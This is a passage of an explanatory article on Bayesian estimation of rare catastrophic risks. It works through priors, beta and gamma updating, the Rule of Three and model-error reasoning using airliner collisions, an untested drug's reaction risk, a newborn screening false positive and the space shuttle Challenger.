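# Bayesian estimation of catastrophic risk from sparse evidence

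## How a prior belief and a record of events are combined

Bayesian estimation of catastrophic risk assigns a probability to disasters that have happened once or twice, or never. The analyst states a belief about the risk, then revises it using Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, while frequentists treat it as how often something happens in repeated trials. Plain counting works badly for rare disasters, because an accident that nobody has seen has an observed frequency of zero but could still happen. Insurers met this problem early, since a customer can ask for a price whether or not a record exists. Engineers have since used Bayesian estimation on reactors and spacecraft, and researchers now use it on AI systems.

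In a well-known early case, the chief executive of the Insurance Company of North America asked its chief actuary, L. H. Longley-Cook, at a Christmas party in 1954 how likely it was that two passenger planes would collide in mid-air. *Bayes' Gift*, Goldman's history of Bayesian methods among actuaries, quotes the reply of 6 January 1955, which forecast between zero and four collisions in ten years if conditions stayed the same. Longley-Cook added that the company could not ignore the possibility in its pricing and that reinsurance seemed essential.

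The forecast covered only "air carrier-to-air carrier collisions", in the wording given by Jaffe (2013) in *Actuaries as Heroes*. Other mid-air collisions were common. *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an accident review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, puts the number of mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 through 1955 at eighty, none of them between two large airliners. Six days after Longley-Cook's memo, a TWA airliner climbing out of the Cincinnati airport hit a DC-3, and all 15 people aboard the two planes died. That collision was also outside the forecast, because the DC-3 was a private plane.

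### Five quiet years

In *Getting into Bayesian Wizardry*, a set of slides for actuaries, Charpentier (2014) represented five years without a collision as a sample of five zeros. Gesmann (2015), in *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet*, worked through the calculation, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of a collision. The calculation needs a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of p before the evidence is counted. Gesmann chose the uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

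The likelihood is the probability of the observed record for each value of p. Five years without a collision have probability (1 − p)^5, which is about 3% if p is 50% and 59% if p is 10%. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood shifts belief toward small values of p, and rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1 gives the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence. Here the posterior density is 6(1 − p)^5. Its average is 1/7, so the estimated chance of a collision in the coming year is 14.3%.

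The posterior also yields a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Gesmann's 95% interval for p runs from 0 to 39%, with all of the excluded 5% above it. An interval that excludes 2.5% at each end runs from 0.4% to 46%, so it helps to know which kind an author means. A frequentist 95% confidence interval instead comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. When all five observations are zero, the usual textbook approximation gives an interval centred on zero with zero width. Frequentists have better intervals for this situation, so the common claim that they could only have answered "no chance" is a little unfair.

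Gesmann rounded the upper limit for p to 40% a year and multiplied it by ten years to get Longley-Cook's figure of four collisions. This is a shortcut, because the upper limit for p is not the same as the upper limit for the number of collisions. The full calculation still supports the figure. Averaged over the posterior, the probability of zero to four collision years in the next ten is 94%.

All of this is a reconstruction. Goldman describes Longley-Cook working from data on airline accidents in general, with ideas from Arthur Bailey, an actuary who connected Bayes' rule to insurance pricing in 1950. No published account shows Longley-Cook starting from a uniform prior and five zeros.

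Two collisions followed within the ten years. On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided at about 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. (Jaffe misdates this crash to 1957.) In December 1960 a United DC-8 and another TWA Super Constellation collided over New York. The FAA's *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation* reports 128 dead aboard the planes and six on the ground in Brooklyn.

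The forecast of zero to four collisions came true, and actuaries like to retell it. But its success is weak evidence for the method, because a count in that range was more than 90% likely whether the true rate was one collision in fifty years or one in five.

### Bayes' rule

The updating step above is one use of a general rule. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. There are two ways to work out the probability that both hold: multiply the probability of H by the probability of E given H, or multiply the probability of E by the probability of H given E. The two products are equal, and dividing by P(E) leaves Bayes' rule:

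P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

That last quantity is often the awkward one to compute. When the question is how two hypotheses compare, it cancels, and the rule takes its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

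The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose that the yearly chance of a collision is either 1 in 5 or 1 in 50, and that the two are equally probable at first. Five years without a collision have probability 0.33 if the chance is 1 in 5 and 0.90 if it is 1 in 50. The likelihood ratio is about 2.8 in favour of 1 in 50, so the probability that this is the true chance rises from 50% to 73%. If a collision then happens in the sixth year, that event is ten times more probable under the higher risk (0.2 against 0.02), and the odds become about 3.6 to 1 in favour of 1 in 5.

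One accident more than reversed the change in the probabilities produced by five years without one. This is typical of rare disasters, because a year without an accident is likely under both hypotheses and so barely changes their relative probability, while an accident is much more likely under one than the other.

Evidence cannot change a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who began by treating a collision between two airliners as impossible would have to keep doing so even after the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Statisticians therefore assign some probability, however small, to anything that is logically possible.

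### Updating for trials and for time

With a whole range of possible values for p, the arithmetic could get heavy. It stays light if the prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). A record of s events in n trials has a likelihood proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s), with mean (a + s) / (a + b + n)

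The numbers a and b thus act like counts of events and non-events already seen. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and five years without a collision turn it into Beta(1, 6), with mean 1/7. Gesmann also extended the case to 2015 and counted eleven collisions with more than 100 deaths in sixty years. That gives Beta(12, 50) and a chance of about 19% a year. The count includes collisions with military aircraft, so the event differs somewhat from Longley-Cook's.

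With a = b = 1, a record of s events in n trials gives an estimate of (s + 1) / (n + 2), a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Understanding Uncertainty's *Laplace's law of succession*, a page from a University of Cambridge programme, derives it by the same steps as above, with s events in place of none. Laplace applied the formula to five thousand years of daily sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule is for someone who knows only the count, and people seldom know so little. Statisticians also disagree about whether a uniform prior is the right way to represent complete ignorance, and this dispute matters a good deal for a drug reaction not seen in 167 patients.

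Actuaries had been using a close relative of the beta formula for decades before most of them called it Bayesian. Goldman traces it to a committee under Albert Whitney, which in 1918 had to set workers' compensation premiums for employers with few claims. The committee took a weighted average:

new rate = Z × the employer's own rate + (1 − Z) × the prior rate, where Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the number of observations and K determines the weight given to the prior. The mean of an updated beta distribution has this form, with K = a + b. For the airliners, K is 2 and n is 5, so the record gets a weight of 5/7 and the prior a weight of 2/7. The record's rate is zero, and the prior's average is one half, since a uniform prior makes a collision in any given year as likely as not. The estimate is therefore 2/7 of one half, or 1/7. The five years without a collision reduced the estimate from one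 half to 1/7, but all of what remains comes from an assumption that no one in the airline business would have accepted.

Many hazards have no natural trials and simply run on through time. For these the unknown is a rate λ, in events per year or per flight hour, and the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b). Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). If events arrive independently at a constant rate, y events in an exposure of E years have a likelihood proportional to λ^y × e^(−λE), and again the exponents add:

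Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + y, b + E), with mean (a + y) / (b + E)

In a Gamma(a, b) prior, a acts like the number of events already seen and b like the time already observed. For airliner collisions, a Gamma(1, 5) prior is equivalent to having seen one collision in five years. Five years without a collision change it to Gamma(1, 10), with a mean of 0.1 collisions a year. Two collisions in the following decade change it to Gamma(3, 20), with a mean of 0.15. Analysts also apply Laplace's rule to time by dividing it into years, as Gesmann did, but they must then choose how long each period should be, a problem that arises in estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

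### The unknown rate and the next ten years

The chance p and the rate λ are fixed but unknown. An insurer wants the probability that the event happens during the contract period, which is called the predictive probability. It is the chance of the event averaged over all possible values of p or λ, with each value weighted by its posterior probability.

The predictive probability for a single year equals the posterior mean, but over ten years the uncertainty in p also matters. Treating 1/7 as the known yearly chance of a collision gives a 79% probability of at least one in ten years, while averaging over the posterior gives 62.5%. The results differ because the same unknown p applies to all ten years. If p is really 2%, all ten years are likely to pass without a collision, and a calculation that fixes p at 1/7 leaves out that possibility.

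With a Gamma(a, b) prior and y events observed over an exposure of E, the predictive probability of no event in a coming period of length t is ((b + E) / (b + E + t))^(a + y). The posterior after the five years without a collision is Gamma(1, 10), so the probability of at least one collision in the next ten years is 50%. Treating the rate as known to be 0.1, the posterior mean, would give 63%.

### When the starting point stops mattering

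Suppose one actuary starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and another from a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, and both update on the same record.

| Record | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) | Estimate from Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 50% | 1% |
| 0 events in 5 trials | 14.3% | 0.95% |
| 2 events in 100 trials | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 20 events in 1,000 trials | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The two could quote nearly the same premium after a thousand trials, but after five their estimates differ by a factor of fifteen. Their credible intervals also differ widely, running from 0 to 39% for one and from 0 to 2.8% for the other, although the evidence is identical. A credible interval covers the uncertainty that remains if the prior is right, so it does not account for errors in the prior.

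With only five trials, most of the effort should go into the prior. An informative prior is built from what is known about similar things, and insurers have long used rough ones. Gesmann recalled, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), that Lloyd's of London, the first company to insure a car, treated it as a ship that navigated on land.

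Evidence with few events can be as sparse as evidence with few trials, even when the record is very long. The priors Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) both have an average of 1%. After 10,000 trials without an event, the estimates are about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Another million trials without an event would lower both estimates but leave them about a factor of ten apart, because the estimate stays roughly proportional to a, the prior's first parameter, which acts as a count of events already seen.

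Evidence is also sparse when past trials differ from the case being estimated, and the formulas do not detect the difference. The beta calculation assumes that p is the same every year. According to the FAA, US air traffic had more than doubled since the end of the Second World War, while radar covered only the areas around large airports and pilots elsewhere relied on seeing each other in time. Doubling the number of aircraft roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide, so the early 1950s were safer than the years whose risk Longley-Cook had to estimate. After the Grand Canyon collision, the government began to rebuild air traffic control, which reduced the risk. Measuring exposure in flights instead of years would have corrected for some of the growth in traffic, but not for the changes to air traffic control.

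Records of related events can partly make up for the lack of direct evidence. There were eighty American collisions in 1950–55, or about 13 a year. None was between two large airliners, so Laplace's rule estimates the share of such collisions at 1 in 82. Multiplying the two gives 0.16 airliner collisions a year, close to Gesmann's 1/7. The match is partly luck, because the count runs a year past the memo and a uniform prior is no easier to defend for the share than for the yearly chance. But only the share depends on a guess, since the overall collision rate comes from eighty real events.

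## A drug reaction not seen in 167 patients

Radiologists inject contrast agents to make blood vessels and organs show up on a scan. Suppose that over many years one such agent has caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. An early report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. Hanley and Lippman-Hand used this example in a 1983 paper for doctors, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) reworked it with Bayesian methods in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*.

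A doctor choosing between the two agents needs an estimate of the new one's reaction risk, and zero is not a reasonable estimate. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

### The Rule of Three

One approach is to ask how high the risk could be before a zero-event record of this length became surprising. If every patient has the same chance p of a reaction, independently of the others, the probability of no reactions in n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

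n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This approximation, called the Rule of Three, gives an upper limit of 1.8% for 167 patients. If the risk were higher, the chance of seeing no reactions in that many patients would be below 5%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. It guards against overconfidence there, since even 50 operations without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate of 6%. It helps less in choosing between contrast agents, because the limit of 1.8% is twelve times the old agent's risk. Lowering the limit to 0.15% would take 2,000 patients without a reaction.

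The 1.8% is a frequentist confidence limit, not the end of a credible interval. A uniform prior gives almost the same limit, 3/(n + 1), but other uninformative priors give quite different limits, so the near match does not give the rule a Bayesian justification.

### Uninformative priors at zero events

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is the textbook choice. The best-known alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). Some statisticians like the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), because its posterior mean always equals the observed frequency, although it is a limiting case and not a proper probability distribution. Kerman (2011) proposed Beta(1/3, 1/3) in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*. With this prior, the true risk is about equally likely to be above or below the observed frequency once at least one event has occurred.

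The table gives the results for 167 patients without a reaction. The risk has a 95% posterior probability of lying below the 95% point.

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% point | Probability that the new agent is safer than the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.59% | 1.8% | 22% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.30% | 1.1% | 52% |
| Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.20% | 0.9% | 66% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.006% | 0.002% | 99% |
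| Beta(0, 0), as a limit | 0 | 0 | 100% |

So two doctors who both claim to know nothing about the new agent could read the same report and disagree about whether to switch.

The reason is the likelihood, (1 − p)^167. It is 98% if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and 99.98% if the risk is 1 in a million, so 167 patients without a reaction are about equally likely in either case. The record is strong evidence only against risks of a few percent or more. Smaller risks keep roughly the relative probabilities they had in the prior, and the priors differ enormously in that range. Before any patient has received the new agent, the uniform prior gives a 0.15% chance that it is safer than the old one, the Jeffreys prior gives 2.5%, and Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives 47%. Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts nearly all its probability very close to 0 or very close to 1. A few patients without a reaction rule out the risks near 1,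 which leaves almost all the probability near 0.

A single reaction would have changed this, because it would have shown that the risk was not zero. With one reaction in 167 patients, the posterior means would range from 0.6% under the Haldane prior to 1.2% under the uniform prior. With ten reactions, they would range from 6.0% to 6.5%. Kerman writes that when the count is zero, the likelihood offers no evidence that the risk differs from zero, "so the prior must provide all the evidence to the contrary".

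Some statisticians still defend the uniform prior as the default. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) showed in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that it is one of only two common uninformative priors that agree with the Rule of Three. Breitung and Maes (2015) wrote *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* after someone on Canadian television called a set of gas pipeline joints absolutely safe because none had ever failed. They favour the uniform prior because its intervals contain the true value as often as they should, on average, and are the shortest that do.

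But that average gives equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 1, so it already assumes a uniform prior. It counts drugs that harm more than 90% of patients as heavily as drugs that harm fewer than 10%. Winkler and colleagues object to all the symmetrical priors on similar grounds, since each puts half its probability on risks above 50%, which no radiologist would believe of a contrast agent.

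It is also possible that the new agent cannot cause the reaction. In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024) propose a way to put some prior probability on a risk of exactly zero, a need they trace to Jeffreys. The result then depends heavily on how the remaining probability is assigned to nonzero risks. Suppose a doctor gives a 50% chance that the reaction is impossible and spreads the other 50% uniformly over all risks. Under the uniform prior, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients is only 1/168, so the probability that the reaction is impossible rises to 99.4%. If the doctor instead puts the other 50% on the new agent having the old agent's risk, the same record raises the probability to only 56%.

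### Building a prior from the old agent's record

Winkler and colleagues asked what a doctor might reasonably have believed before the report on the 167 patients. A natural prior mean is 0.15%, the old agent's risk. They supposed that the doctor was 95% sure that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, five times the old agent's risk.

These two judgements are meant to determine the two parameters, a and b, of a beta distribution. The mean is a / (a + b), so setting it to 0.0015 makes b about 666 times a. The analyst then tries values of a in a spreadsheet until 95% of the probability lies below 0.75%. Winkler and colleagues arrived at Beta(0.042, 27.96), which is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients.

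Adding the 167 patients gives a posterior of Beta(0.042, 194.96). Its mean, 0.022%, is the probability that the next patient will have the reaction, and its 95th percentile is 0.11%. On these figures, the new agent is probably much safer than the old one.

That is a lot to learn from 167 patients, and the method is flawed because two different beta distributions can have the same mean and 95% point. Kerman found two quite different solutions when he applied it to a similar case, a placebo group with 2 adverse events in 1,400 patients. The contrast agent also has a second possible prior, roughly Beta(0.224, 149.1). Updated on the 167 patients, it gives a mean of 0.071% and a 95% point of 0.35%. Both are more than three times the published figures, and the 95% point is no longer below the old agent's risk.

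There are two solutions because the 95% point equals five times the mean at two values of a. As a increases with the mean fixed at 0.15%, the 95% point rises from near zero to almost six times the mean, then falls back towards the mean.

Asking the doctor for the median as well would settle the choice. Under Beta(0.042, 27.96), the median risk is 1 in 700 million, which is an extraordinary thing to believe about an untested drug. Under the second solution, the median is about 1 in 5,000, which seems much closer to what a doctor might think, so 0.07% is a better estimate than 0.022%. Kerman recommends building informative priors around the median.

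Winkler and colleagues varied the strength of their prior from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, and the 95% point after the report never rose above 0.4%. The Rule of Three's 1.8% is therefore far too high for anyone who accepts the old agent as a guide. But all these priors have a mean of 0.15%, and a doctor who had seen new drugs turn out worse than expected might choose a higher one.

### Casey's test result

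The three statisticians became interested in zero-event records because Smith's daughter Casey, born in January 1995, tested positive in an experimental screening programme at Duke University. *Casey's Problem* (Smith and Winkler, 1999) describes what happened. The test looked for a molecule that builds up in the blood when a child lacks an enzyme needed to digest certain fats. Without treatment, the disorder often causes sudden death or severe illness in the first months of life. The programme had tested about 13,000 newborns without a positive result before Casey's. When her parents pressed the doctor for a probability that she had the disorder, he put it at 80 to 90%.

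The answer depends on how rare the disorder is and how often a healthy baby tests positive. The doctor thought that about 1 newborn in 40,000 had some disorder of this family, and that Casey's was among the rarer of the eight known types. Smith and Winkler settled on 1 in 250,000 for Casey's disorder. They based their prior for the false-positive rate on other screening tests, which wrongly flag between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 healthy people. They chose a mean of 1 in 1,000 and gave it the weight of 1,000 tests, which is Beta(1, 999). The 13,000 correct negatives changed this to Beta(1, 13,999), with a mean of 1 in 14,000.

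Among 3.5 million newborns, about 14 would have the disorder, and the test would detect nearly all of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 14,000, it would also flag 250 healthy babies. So about 14 of the 264 babies who test positive would have the disorder, which put Casey's chance at 5.3%.

In a later note to the parents, the doctor called the false-positive rate "essentially zero". Smith and Winkler reply that the prevalence is also essentially zero, so the chance that a positive result is correct depends on the ratio of the two. To get an answer in the doctor's range with a prior given as much weight as 1,000 tests, they would have had to expect a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 before the programme began.

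As with the contrast agent, the result depends heavily on a, the number of imaginary events in the prior. The uniform prior gives Casey a 4.9% chance of having the disorder, close to the 5.3% from the informative prior, because a is 1 in both. If the informative prior keeps its mean of 1 in 1,000 but has the weight of only 100 tests, a falls to 0.1 and Casey's chance rises to 34%.

Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy. This is some evidence against the doctor's figure, since the statisticians' estimate made a healthy baby five to nine times more probable than the doctor's did. By 1999 the programme had tested 93,000 newborns, and Casey was still the only false positive for her disorder. Updating the same prior on that record gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 47,000, and a baby with Casey's result would then have a 16% chance of being ill. So the statisticians' 5.3% may have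 been too low, though it was much closer to 16% than the doctor's 80 to 90% was.

False positives for the same marker have since proved common elsewhere. Mitchell, Scott-Schwoerer and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Newborn Screening for VLCADD*, explain that healthy and affected babies have overlapping values, so it is hard to catch the true cases without also flagging healthy babies. Healthy babies also differ in their risk of a false positive, although the beta calculation assumes the risk is the same for all of them. *Characteristic Findings of Infants with Transient Elevation of Acylcarnitines in Neonatal Screening*, a study of babies with false-positive results, found that they had lost significantly more weight by the time of the blood test.

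### When a cautious input understates the danger

A cautious analyst might have used the Rule of Three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the test would flag about 808 healthy babies among the 3.5 million, and Casey's chance of having the disorder would fall to 1.7%. Smith, Winkler and Fryback give this figure in *The First Positive* (2000) and 1.8% in their 2002 paper. Both figures are about a third of the 5.3% from the full analysis.

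The analyst's caution about the test lowered the estimated probability of the disease the parents were worried about. The more false positives a test produces, the weaker the evidence from a positive result. At the other extreme, assuming no false positives at all makes the disease certain. In Casey's case the next step was more blood and urine tests, which were worth doing whether the probability of disease was 1.7% or 5.3%. The difference could have mattered a great deal if the next step had been surgery.

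The same thing can happen with the contrast agents. A doctor who compares the new agent's upper limit of 1.8% with the old agent's average of 0.15% will stay with the old one. If the new agent's risk is really 0.07%, that decision causes eight extra reactions in every 10,000 patients.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should use all the information they have and report the whole posterior. The posterior mean is enough for a single patient such as Casey, but a hospital planning to screen thousands of babies also needs the spread, because it has to prepare for a false-positive rate well above that mean.

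Candour still depends on choosing the prior honestly. A company keen to sell the new agent could choose Beta(0.042, 27.96) and report a risk of 0.022%, and few readers would notice that the prior's median is 1 in 700 million. The Rule of Three leaves less room for this kind of manipulation, so a regulator could fairly ask for that figure as well.

### Two objections to the informative prior

When Fairley wrote *Assessment for Catastrophic Risks* (1981), people were citing the absence of catastrophes in nuclear power and in the transport of liquefied natural gas as evidence of safety. Fairley called such a record "of cold comfort in ruling out catastrophic events" and argued that experience does little to establish very small probabilities without strong models and assumptions.

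The absence of reactions in 167 patients does little to distinguish between small risks. Its probability is 78% if the contrast agent's risk is 0.15% and 97.5% if the risk is ten times lower, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. The estimates of 0.022% and 0.071% used the same patient record and the same two judgements about the prior, so the patient data do not explain the difference between them. The record is strong evidence only against large risks. If the agent harmed 1 patient in 20, the chance of seeing no reactions would be about 1 in 5,000.

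Casey's case is less favourable to Fairley. Without the 13,000 negative results, the false-positive rate would have stayed at 1 in 1,000 and her chance of having the disorder would have been 0.4%. Those results raised it to 5.3%, because 13,000 tests greatly outweighed a prior equivalent to 1,000 tests.

Fairley also warned about bias in choosing which accidents and operations to count. If hospitals are quicker to publish when nothing has gone wrong, the sample of 167 patients makes the drug look safer than it is, and no choice of prior corrects for that.

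Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object to relying on expert priors. Experts struggle to be precise about very small probabilities. They are also supposed to state their prior before seeing the data, but Smith and Winkler already knew about the 13,000 negative results when they chose theirs.

Quigley and Revie propose a minimax estimate, which minimises the worst-case expected error. Its pessimism is somewhat like that of the least favourable priors in work on driverless cars. The standard minimax formula for p under squared error gives 3.6% for the 167 patients, twice the Rule of Three's upper limit. Quigley and Revie therefore instead estimate the probability that a second group of the same size would have no more events than the first. For a large group without events, the minimax estimate of this probability is about 2/3. Solving (1 − p)^n = 2/3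 gives p ≈ 0.405/n, which they simplify to 1/(2.5n).

For the new contrast agent this comes to 0.24%, higher than the old agent's 0.15%, so a doctor who relied on it would not switch. But the formula uses only the number of patients. It would also give 0.24% for salt water if 167 people had received it without a reaction. Its estimate is almost the same as the posterior mean from a Beta(0.4, 0.4) prior, so in this example it amounts to one more uninformative prior.

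In Casey's case the minimax false-positive rate is 1 in 32,500, which gives an 11% chance that she had the disorder. The later record of 93,000 newborns implies a 16% chance, so the minimax estimate is closer than Smith and Winkler's 5.3%. They based their prior mean of 1 in 1,000 on older kinds of test, which turned out to be less accurate than the one Casey was given.

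## The space shuttle before and after Challenger

Before the space shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA had to decide how far the record of older rockets applied to it. NASA's managers decided that it hardly applied. They put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Challenger broke apart on the 25th shuttle flight, on 28 January 1986, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. All seven astronauts died.

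The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He pointed out that if the risk of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per launch, NASA could have launched daily for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

### The figures of 1986

The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman took 1 in 50 as a fairer figure for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. A shuttle had two boosters and could not survive the loss of either, so a risk of 1 in 50 per booster meant about 1 in 25 per flight. The first 25 flights used 50 boosters, and one failed. A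 rate of 1 in 50 predicts one failure on average, but the chance of exactly one was 37%, so the exact match was partly luck.

NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that people take more care over a vehicle that does. This is a reasonable objection to the reference class, but it doesn't provide an alternative estimate, and the officials wrote only that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". According to a NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the agency had given up risk analysis during the Apollo programme because the estimates were disturbingly high and it wanted to avoid public concern. That left engineering judgement, which produced risk estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

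The disagreement over the shuttle's main engines was just as wide. Management again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman worked from the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Since the engineers were clearly fixing faults, he guessed at one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so this comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the faults the engineers already knew about and had not fixed.

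### An overconfident prior

A manager who believed the official figure might have expressed it as a Beta(1, 99,999) prior, which has a mean of 1 in 100,000. One loss in 25 flights updates this to Beta(2, 100,023), with a mean of about 1 in 50,000. The manager could therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly after Challenger and still expect only about one loss in the next 50,000 flights.

The Beta(1, 99,999) prior is too strong because it carries as much weight as a record of about 100,000 flights, which nobody had. If NASA had gone on losing one shuttle in every 25, the manager's estimate would have reached 1 in 50 only after another 100,000 flights and some 4,000 losses. The prior assigns a probability of about 10^−877 to a risk above 1 in 50. Enough evidence could still overcome it, unlike a prior of exactly zero, but no space programme could fly that many missions.

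The prior's low mean did much less harm than its weight. Beta(0.001, 99.999) also has a mean of 1 in 100,000, but it has the weight of only 100 flights, and Challenger would have raised its mean to 1 in 125.

Another way to hold the official belief is to trust it while admitting that it could be badly wrong. Suppose that a manager gives 99% to the official rate of 1 in 100,000 and 1% to the possibility that the official model is wrong and the rate is 1 in 50 per flight. The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is

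0.98^24 × 0.02 = 1.23% if the rate is 1 in 50

0.99999^24 × 0.00001 = 0.001% if the rate is 1 in 100,000

The likelihood ratio is about 1,230. The prior odds were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are about 12 to 1, and the probability that the official model was wrong rises from 1% to 93%. Using 1 in 25, the historical rate for a pair of boosters, would give 94%. A prior probability of only 0.1% would still have risen to 55%.

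The table shows how estimates from these two priors change over the record. It also includes a third prior, which is based on the booster history and gives that history the weight of 25 flights.

| Prior | Before the first flight | After 24 safe flights | After Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99,999) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 99% on 1 in 100,000, 1% on 1 in 50 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 54 |
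| Beta(1, 24) | 1 in 25 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 25 |

The 24 safe flights should have provided little reassurance. The probability of that many in a row is 62% if the failure rate is 1 in 50 and almost 100% at the official rate, so they lower the 1% doubt about the official rate only to 0.6%. NASA nevertheless cited successful flights as a reason to accept the same faults again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

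### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A doubt of 1% changes the estimate a great deal even before the first flight, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,800. About 95% of that larger risk comes from the possibility that the official model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about scientific reports that assign tiny probabilities to catastrophes. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that the reader wants is

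P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument alone then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure.

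A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though the arithmetic is simple and a life is at stake. Ord and colleagues also split the soundness of an argument into three parts: an adequate background theory, an adequate model built from it, and a correct calculation. Someone who is 99% sure of each should still allow about a 3% chance that the argument fails somewhere.

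NASA's work on the booster joints shows how a model can fail. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. Engineers fitted a formula in which erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat, although some measurements were twice what the formula predicted. On one flight, the gas eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials cited a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. Even a correct calculation with this formula could not have predicted how deep the erosion would go under new conditions.

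Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but they argue that when a report says one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. A more serious difficulty is estimating P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In the example above, both values of 1 in 1,000 are assumed. If P(X | not A) were one in a million instead, allowing for a flaw would only double the report's figure. A bad proof of safety leaves the reader with whatever he or she would have believed without it; it does not make the activity dangerous. For the shuttle, Ullian's count supplied that belief. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, where no such count exists.

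A second, independent argument also helps, because the reader would then be misled only if both were flawed. The managers' estimates for the whole shuttle and for its engines are not independent, since the same people reached the same figure of 1 in 100,000 by the same kind of judgement.

### Pooling the records of other rockets

NASA resumed flights in 1988 and planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe to Jupiter, in October 1989. By then the shuttle had flown 30 times, and one of its 60 boosters had failed. NASA needed to estimate the probability of booster failure for that launch, partly because of the plutonium.

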